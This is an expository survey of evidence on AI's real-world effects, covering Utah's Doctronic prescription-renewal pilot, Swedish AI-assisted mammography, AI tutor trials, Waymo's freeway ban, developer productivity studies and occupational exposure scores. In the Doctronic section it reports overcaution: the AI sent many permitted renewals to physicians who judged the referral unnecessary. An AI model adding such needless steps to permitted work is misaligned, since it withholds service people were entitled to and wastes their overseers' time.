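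Doctronic's agreement rate for its first five months depends on how agreement is defined. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Counting a case as agreement if either physician approved raises the rate to 97%. But no second physician reviewed the cases that the first had approved, so the extra review could only raise the rate.

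Doctors also disagree among themselves, so 91% means little without a human baseline. The Utah office's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to report how often the AI and reviewers disagree and how often human reviewers disagree with one another. The second rate serves the same purpose as METR's human patches. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the two rates are about the same and describes the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild. But the second physician sided with the first in about a third of the disputed renewals, so chance differences between doctors don't explain all the disputes. Nonalgorithmic, drawing on state data published by the broadcaster KUER, reports 13 renewals in which both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns.

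Most of the AI's other mistakes were overly cautious. It referred 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral unnecessary 31% of the time, so about 9% of all requests took up a doctor's time needlessly. This costs $H$ but harms nobody. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests. That would save money but might let more bad renewals through, and the earlier agreement rate would no longer apply. Savings have also been limited so far, because the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January to September.

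The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the comparison itself, arguing that every refill requires a fresh assessment and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Department of Commerce refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason in April, but it won't apply in the later stages, when most renewals will go out without that review. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, add that public documents don't show whether the system has access to laboratory results. Some drugs on the list are unsafe to renew without those results, and a reviewer who sees only what the AI collected may approve the AI's mistake.

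Doctronic replies that many people stop taking their medicine because renewing it is too much trouble. If so, the alternative to an AI renewal is often no renewal, and the AI could do good even if it made more errors than a doctor. Agreement rates can't resolve this disagreement, but a trial could if it randomly offered some patients the service and compared their blood pressure, hospital visits and missed doses with those of other patients.

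### Breast screening in Sweden

Swedish researchers ran a trial of that kind for mammography. One group had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sorted mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and also helped readers find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women who entered the trial in 2021 and 2022.

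Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These include the missed cancers that matter most. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 and 93 cancers in groups of about 53,000. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.65 to 1.18, so AI may have changed the rate by anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

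The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. It passed narrowly. Other results were clearer. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Interim figures had shown a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 ecancer report on the full results. The reduction came from giving some mammograms one reading instead of two. Many firms hope for a similar reduction in work when they consider checking only an agent's doubtful answers. The trial measured what happened to the women whose mammograms were read only once, so a screening programme similar to Sweden's has good grounds for adopting the procedure. The trial does not support removing radiologists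 altogether, because at least one of them read every mammogram.

Evidence this good takes a long time to produce. More than three years passed between the last woman's enrolment and publication, because cancers take time to appear. That delay is tolerable for a specialised system that changes little. The developer of a general-purpose model will probably have replaced it several times before such a trial ends, and has to either argue that results for the old model apply to the new one or go back to an earlier stage after a major update.

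### Three trials of AI tutors

Randomised trials of similar products can also produce different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. The researchers asked teachers to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, which Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the effect could be tiny or about twice the reported estimate.

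*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students in remedial mathematics sessions used lessons and exercises from Khan Academy, an education non-profit, and had access to its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Oreopoulos and Low would expect from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students seldom used Khanmigo. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way."

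*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a third trial, in which some high-school students in Turkey used GPT-4 while practising mathematics. On a later exam that everyone took unaided, students who had practised with an ordinary chat interface scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

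The trials don't contradict one another, because they differ in the students' age, the software and what students would otherwise have been doing. The way schools used the tutor is one plausible explanation for the different results. In Sierra Leone, teachers built it into lessons and 69% of students engaged with it, while in Tennessee students had to choose to ask for help. A separate experiment in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) weakly supports this explanation. Results on a later test were most encouraging when the AI was part of a routine that required students to master each exercise, but the gains were only marginally significant.

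A tutor can also do harm without making mistakes a grader would count. If it answers every question correctly but students practise less as a result, they learn less despite its 100% success rate. The loss is in the students' own work, so only an outcome such as a later exam can measure it. A ministry planning teacher-led lessons in similar schools can reasonably start from the Sierra Leone result. A Tennessee district that already uses Khan Academy has little reason to expect higher scores from adding Khanmigo, unless it also changes how students use it.

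### Waymo's crash record and freeway pause

Waymo's driverless taxis have driven far enough for monitoring to produce precise averages. Waymo's own published analyses show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. The results depend on how Waymo chose the drivers for comparison, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways anyway. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered the same construction closure on US Route 101. A separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety" and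 describes a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break.

The crash record and the ban are compatible. A car that enters a closure without hitting anything doesn't appear in the crash statistics. Cars can also have an excellent average over many millions of miles and still handle one unusual situation badly, and a car that drives into a work zone could kill several people. The three cars that entered one closure seem to have made the same error. A single software update could in principle have corrected the whole fleet, but the department noted that the problem had persisted despite corrective steps after similar incidents in May.

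The department restricted the cars only on freeways, where the evidence was bad. They still carry passengers on city streets, where their crash record is a good reason to let them continue. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that freeway testing will continue with trained specialists, which returns Waymo to an earlier stage there. The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluates the cars' performance.

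California will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Another 100 million ordinary miles would provide little evidence of that. About 300 varied construction closures without an incursion would rule out a failure rate above 1% per closure at 95% confidence. Even a 1% rate may be too high for a fleet that encounters closures every day.

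## From faster tasks to more output

An agent can be accurate and cheap enough to use without making a firm more productive. Suppose the accounting firm's agent drafts answers to tax questions in minutes, but the partners can approve only 40 a day. Clients will get at most 40 answers a day, however fast the agent becomes. The staff who used to write the drafts will have more time for other work, but the firm may not use that time well.

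Most of the evidence on this step comes from programming, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record nearly every change they make.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on several processors at once. The same arithmetic applies to people's work. If a step takes up a share $f$ of the working time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

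$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose coding is 30% of a programmer's work and AI makes it three times faster. A job that took 100 hours now takes 80, with 10 for coding and 70 for everything else, so the programmer works 1.25 times as fast. If coding became instantaneous, the job would still take 70 hours, and the programmer would work 1.43 times as fast. In a blog post, Dubach (2026) puts coding at 25% to 35% of software work, which gives upper limits on the overall speedup of 1.33 and 1.54 times.

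| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Three times faster | Ten times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Doing 60% of the work three times as fast saves more time than doing 30% of it instantly. A tool that also helps with testing and review can therefore save more time than one that writes code even faster.

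The law assumes that the remaining steps take as long as before. If AI writes longer or less familiar code, reviewing it may take more time. In the example where coding becomes three times faster, the gain disappears if the other 70 hours grow to 90.

It also assumes that other people can keep up. Waiting times grow faster than the workload. In a simple model where changes arrive at random and reviewers can handle 100 a week, a change spends an average of $1/(100-n)$ weeks in review when $n$ arrive each week. An increase from 80 to 95 arrivals a week makes that time four times as long. If more than 100 arrive each week, the queue keeps growing.

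The law can also understate the gain. A programmer who sets agents to work overnight, or runs several at once, has reorganised the work so that coding no longer takes hours away from other tasks. People also start doing tasks that were not worth the effort before.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

A programmer might never build a chart of server errors because it would take 20 hours. An agent could cut that to one hour of the programmer's time. The programmer would then be 20 times faster at this task, but if the chart is worth only two hours of work, the gain is one hour, not 19. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call such cases "Cadillac tasks".

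AI's effect on work can be measured in three ways: the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on the tasks they choose now, and the increase in the value of what they produce. The speed-up on old tasks understates the increase in value because it ignores useful new work. The speed-up on new tasks overstates it because people choose tasks that suit AI.

*Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives an example in which people use Claude for 11% of American work, weighted by wages, and it cuts the time needed by 80%. Amdahl's law, which keeps the mix of tasks fixed, gives a gain of about 10%. Economists often assume instead that when a task becomes cheaper, people do just enough more of it to keep each task's share of spending the same. Under that assumption, the gain is $0.11 \times \ln 5$, or around 17%. METR thinks the 17% estimate is probably too high.

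Many estimates of time saved cover only the tasks people now give to AI. For example, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The seven METR staff who produced the transcripts in January 2026 appeared to work 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own estimates, since some of the code it counted might never have existed without AI.

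### METR's randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment METR ran in early 2025 to test whether AI saved programmers time. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

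Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. In screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

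Becker and colleagues studied developers who knew the code extremely well, on projects averaging over a million lines, and did not claim that AI slowed down programmers in general. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues had given 96 Google engineers the same task and found that those with AI finished about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error.

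The slowdown finding is out of date because it concerns models from early 2025. The developers' mistaken belief is still relevant because companies continue to measure productivity by asking their staff. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

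METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the original developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. The new developers' time fell by 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR calls these results an unreliable signal. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR also cut the pay from \$150 an hour to \$50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and the true speed-up is probably larger.

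Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long each task took. Time per task is the wrong measure for them, because a developer who supervises three agents, each working at a person's speed, finishes three tasks in the time a person takes to finish one.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. The speed-up was 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD got a speed-up of roughly 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those AI helped most. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI, but nobody can calculate from the submitted tasks how much AI would have helped with the missing ones.

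### The 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

A firm whose programmers already use AI instead needs to know whether a newer model will help them finish more work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used an interruption in access to Claude Fable 5 to test this. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model, a US export control directive cut off every customer's access for 19 days. Most users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

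Hua found 297 developers whose public pull requests named Fable 5. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and Claude Code can add a line to it naming the model that helped. Of these developers' pull requests, 82% named Fable 5 before the suspension, under 1% during it and 27% after it. Hua compared the share of their pull requests merged within seven days in each period, then subtracted the change over the same dates among developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the suspension.

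Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). People used it for only part of their work, so Hua also estimated the effect on each pull request where they used it. That effect was 2.7 points (interval −2.6 to +8.0).

Hua then followed 1,208 developers through five upgrades of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models in 2026, comparing the week before each upgrade with the week after. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the ones they replaced, where scores were available for both. The developers' merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). The share of pull requests that failed automatic checks did not fall.

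Hua's main explanation is that the older models could already do the work people gave them. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, respondents said they mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check and where mistakes mattered little. Developers' pull requests described about as many files and new features as before, so they do not seem to have started giving the new models harder work. Hua also suspects that SWE-Bench Pro represents everyday programming poorly, and OpenAI had already judged about 30% of the benchmark's tasks broken.

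The merge rate is a weak measure of output for these developers. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the developer considered the work finished, a much lower standard than that of the maintainers METR hired to review AI patches. In the week before an upgrade, developers merged 94.5% of their pull requests, so even a perfect model could raise that rate by only 5.5 percentage points. If Fable 5 cut a three-hour job to one hour, or produced code with fewer bugs, the merge rate might not change.

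Hua checked some outcomes with more room to rise. The share merged within an hour started at about 75% and did not increase. The merge rate among developers who had unmerged work before an upgrade did not increase either.

The number merged per week has no upper limit, but Hua's estimate of it is imprecise. The confidence interval includes a 10% gain, and five successive gains of that size would raise output by 61%, compared with 13% at the central estimate of 2.4%. A week may also be too short for people to learn what they can delegate to a new model. The study is good evidence against a large, immediate jump in merged work after an 11-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro, but the claim in its title is broader.

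### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company over 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 opened before the announcement.

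To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues used data on 802 developers. They compared each person's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is a factor of 1.46. It leaves out anything that helped everyone at once, such as automatic code review, so they put the true effect between about 1.5 and 2.09. However, developers chose for themselves when to start. Two alternative methods also put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the 5% level.

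The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with further use. A comparison over a single week would miss most of that growth. Output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones it rose by 12%, which could be due to chance. The smaller gain in older repositories is consistent with the slowdown METR found in large, mature projects.

He and colleagues found little sign that employees met their managers' public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output.

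The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, automatic reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests. If coding was 30% of the work and AI sped up only coding, Amdahl's law would not allow output to double. The company exceeded that limit partly by having people review a smaller share of pull requests.

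Whether this was a good decision depends on the quality of the code. The share of merged changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues had no data on defects or outages, and code that nobody understands may not cause trouble until years later. The output also cost more to produce. Spending on Claude Code rose from \$42 per developer per month in July 2025 to \$856 in April 2026.

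Other organisations show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors use AI than to how reviewers treat AI code. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

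### From written code to software people use

A merged pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers, from individual lines of code to released software, on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the increases in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while the agents in the last column edit files under the developer's supervision.

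| Measure of output | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

With agents that work unsupervised added to these tools, the combined increase is 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases.

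Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a more general version of Amdahl's law. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Amdahl's formula corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. The results for autocomplete fit best with 0.25, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to review, test and combine it. With the fitted values, if the output of one stage grows by a factor $A$, the output of the next grows by a factor of

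$$\left(0.75\,A^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

Lines of code grew by a factor of 3.28 with autocomplete. Applying the formula five times, once for each later stage, predicts 9.1% more releases, close to the 10% observed. Unlimited code would raise the prediction only to 9.5%. Agents did better because they also help at later stages. The model is deliberately simple and does not account for programmers possibly moving time from writing code to testing it.

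The fall from 180% to 30% probably exaggerates how much of the gain is lost before release. The figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers but by 62% in the most active quarter, who write most of the code. The result for releases also covers only developers who had released something shortly before adopting AI, a different and much smaller group.

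Demirer and colleagues also have evidence that better models matter. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the tool's effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The model upgrades Hua studied had no such effect on merged work, and He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after three model releases, though with wide margins of error. The results may differ partly because commits can rise without more finished work. The early adopters' results also cover months instead of a week, and other things may have changed in that time.

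The last step is from released software to software that people use. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may have no more time for apps than before. App store data also excludes the software that companies write for their own use, where AI's benefits could be larger.

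### Evidence of more output

The accounting firm could measure the effect on its own output by giving the agent to randomly chosen teams in January and to the rest in July. It should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues share reviewers. If half of a partner's staff doubled their drafts, the other half would wait longer for approval, and the comparison would exaggerate the agent's benefit. People who refuse to work without AI may accept a six-month delay, although some will probably use their own tools in the meantime. The firm can test a new model by withholding it from half the teams for a few months.

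The firm should count finished work, such as returns filed and questions settled, and divide it by everyone's hours, including the partners'. It should also subtract the agent's cost. If it sets the value of each kind of work in advance, producing many trivial memos won't look like progress.

Errors in tax work may not surface until the authorities examine a return, perhaps two years later. Until then, experienced accountants can recheck a random sample of returns from both groups without knowing which teams had the agent. If the teams with the agent finish 20% more work per hour and make no more errors, the firm's output has risen. If they finish the same amount and go home earlier, the agent has still helped them, but the number of finished returns won't reflect that.

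## From tasks to whole jobs

If the accounting firm's teams finish 20% more work an hour, the firm can take on more clients, shorten the week or employ fewer accountants. It can also change what its accountants do. To predict such changes across the economy, researchers need to know what each job consists of, and most look it up in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks.

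Economists were using O\*NET this way long before language models. As *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) describes, they have used its task data to estimate how many jobs could be moved overseas or done from home. For AI, researchers rate how much AI could help with each task in an occupation, then average the ratings to get an "exposure score."

### How exposure scores are built

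Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the most widely cited scores. They began with 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. For each task, a rater judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs, with no loss of quality, and chose one of three labels:

- E0: it could not.
- E1: it could, using only a chatbot such as ChatGPT.
- E2: it could, but only if someone built further software around the model, for example to search a company's own documents.

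An occupation's score is then a weighted sum:

$$E = \sum_i w_i e_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of task $i$ in the job, and the weights add up to 1. The value of $e_i$ is 0 for E0 and 1 for E1. For E2 it is 0, one half or 1, depending on how much credit the researcher gives to software that may not exist yet. In a job of ten equally weighted tasks, with two rated E1 and four rated E2, the score is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6.

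The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but had not worked in most of the occupations. GPT-4 separately rated every task. People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 80.8% of the time, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks. The correlation between their ratings was just 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when E1 and E2 counted equally, so they agreed much better on whether AI could help than on whether it needed extra software.

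With half credit for E2, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. They did not forecast job losses or predict when anyone would adopt AI. Their measure doesn't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, and they cautioned that a high score doesn't necessarily mean AI can fully automate the tasks.

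For example, GPT-4 rated 100% of accountants' tasks as exposed when E2 tasks were given full credit. If every task took exactly half as long, a 40-hour week's work would take 20 hours, but an accountant would still be doing part of every task.

### Credit for software nobody has built

The results depend heavily on how much credit E2 gets. By the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone. Counting exposure through further software raised the figure to as much as 49%.

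*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) had seven newer models rate the tasks again, with news reports, research abstracts and descriptions of working conditions to consult. The table compares the number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for E2 tasks | GPT-4's ratings from 2023 | Seven models' ratings from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
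| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The newer models gave more tasks the E1 label and far fewer the E2 label. Measured exposure has therefore more than doubled since 2023 if E2 tasks get no credit, but fallen by a third if they get full credit. Part of the shift to E1 reflects real progress, because chatbots can now summarise longer documents and look up recent facts. Those tasks counted as E2 in 2023 because the instructions described a model that could read only about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year.

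Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much weight E2 should get. That is true if the question is how to define "exposure". But data could help with a forecast for a specific date, because someone can check how much of the software that raters imagined in 2023 has since been built by companies.

Scores for individual occupations can change even more. In a version that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match actual use of Claude, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

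Exposure scores also depend on the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 instructions to three newer models and found that average exposure diverged 3.6-fold. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found that older models rated tasks about 0.1 lower than their successors did. An analyst who updates the scores using a new rater may therefore mistake the change of rater for progress in AI.

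### What a task list leaves out

An exposure score is only as accurate as the list of tasks behind it, and O\*NET omits some tasks that workers do. According to Lund and colleagues, it also has no separate category for data workers, who help build AI systems. The published scores are too high if the missing tasks are mostly things like calming an anxious client, and too low if they are mostly paperwork.

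The weights are also rough. Eloundou and colleagues counted tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice as heavily as "supplemental" ones, and they acknowledged that ignoring the importance of tasks gave barbers an oddly high score. Mouchel and colleagues used survey answers to estimate how much time each task takes. If four of a job's ten tasks are exposed, the job scores 0.4 with equal weights, but 0.6 with time weights if those four tasks fill 60% of the working week. Time also doesn't measure a task's value. A partner may spend ten minutes signing a tax return, but the client can't file it without the signature.

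Responsibility and coordination are hard to capture in the ratings. The 2023 instructions labelled prescribing allergy medicine as E2 but noted that a person must still make the final decision. They also labelled negotiating contracts as E2, noting that many people would first have to accept new tools. Eloundou and colleagues report that both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have difficulty with such cases. A task can get half or full credit even if the part that needs a responsible person takes as long as before.

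Task lists may leave out some of what makes a worker good at a job. Experienced accountants, for example, know which clients forget to mention a second property, but few could write down how they know. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if task lists don't validly describe how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Lund and colleagues point out that the models in Yin's study disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work, where judgment and relationships matter a great deal. The disagreement shows that these scores are unreliable, but not whether they are too high or too low.

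### One job under three rules

Even a complete list with perfect weights wouldn't determine what happens to the job, because that also depends on how the tasks fit together. Suppose preparing a large company's tax return takes an accountant 40 hours, split equally among ten tasks done in order. A benchmark shows that an agent can do four of them with a 95% success rate. The accountant succeeds at each task 96% of the time. These invented figures are enough to compare three rules for combining tasks.

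**Tasks that add up.** Handing four tasks to the agent saves 16 hours, so a return takes 24 hours. A firm with ten accountants and a fixed number of returns now needs six. Exposure scores are weighted sums, so they also treat tasks as adding up.

**Tasks that multiply.** Now suppose that an error in any task spoils the return. The chance of a flawless return is the product of the ten success rates:

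$$Q = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_{10}$$

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of this kind in 1993. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that Kremer named it after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In such a job, the worst task limits the quality of the whole. If the agent got one of its four tasks right only half the time, at most half of the returns could be flawless, however well everyone did the rest.

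The accountant working alone produces a flawless return 66% of the time ($0.96^{10}$). If the agent takes four tasks and the accountant stops after 24 hours, this falls to 64%. But the accountant could spend all 40 hours on the remaining six tasks. If the error rate is inversely proportional to the time spent, it drops from 4% to 2.4% on each of those tasks, and 70% of returns are flawless. The returns improve even though the agent is slightly worse than the accountant at each of its four tasks. A firm whose clients pay for accuracy would have good reason to keep all ten accountants.

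*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) calls this the "focus" mechanism. It makes the value of automating one task depend on which others a firm has already automated. In the example, giving the agent a fifth task would lower the share of flawless returns from 70.4% to 69.9%, because the accountant now has time to do that task better than the agent. Gans and Goldfarb also show that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, so the job can change abruptly even if AI improves gradually. Workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they still do become more valuable.

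Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. Their argument is persuasive as long as people still do some essential task. Once an agent can do the last of these tasks well, the accountant has no essential work left to spend the freed time on, and a job that had barely changed for years could disappear quickly. A steadily rising exposure score would not show when this was about to happen.

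**Tasks that form a chain.** Work also has to pass between the person and the agent. Suppose the accountant spends three hours explaining and checking each uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work. If the agent's four tasks are consecutive, there is one stretch, and the return takes 27 hours. If they are scattered among the accountant's tasks, there are four stretches, and the return takes 36 hours.

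| Rule | Hours per return | Accountants needed for the same number of returns |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 10 |
| Tasks add up | 24 | 6 |
| Tasks multiply, and the firm uses the time to reduce errors | 40 | 10 |
| Chain, with the agent's tasks together | 27 | about 7 |
| Chain, with the agent's tasks scattered | 36 | 9 |

Every row with AI has the same benchmark result, and the same exposure score if the four tasks are the exposed ones. A prediction that the firm will cut 40% of its accountants assumes the second row.

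*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) develops the chain model. One of its odder results is that a firm may benefit from giving AI a step that a person does better. Suppose the agent handles steps 3 and 4, an accountant does step 5 in four hours, and the agent handles steps 6 and 7. A return then takes 30 hours. The agent is bad at step 5, and repairing its work would take five hours. But giving it the step would save a handover, so the return would take 28 hours.

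A small improvement in AI can therefore matter a lot if it closes a gap in a chain of tasks, while a larger improvement elsewhere may matter little. Benchmarks that test isolated steps don't measure this. Li and colleagues note that GDPval's task for reporters provides a packet of sources and requires an edited article. A model that does this well saves little time if a reporter still has to gather and check the sources, then explain them to the model.

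Demirer, Horton and colleagues find that people are more likely to use AI for a step when they also use it for the neighbouring steps, and that they use it more where exposed steps cluster. This fits the chain model, but a firm can't work out from these findings how many hours a longer chain would save, because the saving depends on its own handovers.

Automating the first few tasks in a job may also achieve little because workers learn from doing them. An accountant who enters figures by hand notices oddities that later help in advising the client. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argues that when doing one task makes workers better at another, they keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, to stay good at the rest. In that case, automating the first few tasks adds little or no output, and automating the remainder adds much more.

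Most jobs probably contain all three patterns. The firm can find out which dominates by recording information that a list of tasks leaves out: the order of the work, the time people spend briefing the agent and checking its output, and how often a mistake in one task forces someone to redo another.

### Whether AI takes the expert tasks

The accountants who keep their jobs may earn more or less, depending on which four tasks the agent takes. If it takes data entry and filing, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people can do it and it pays more. If it takes the difficult judgments, more people can do the remaining work, and competition for it lowers the pay.

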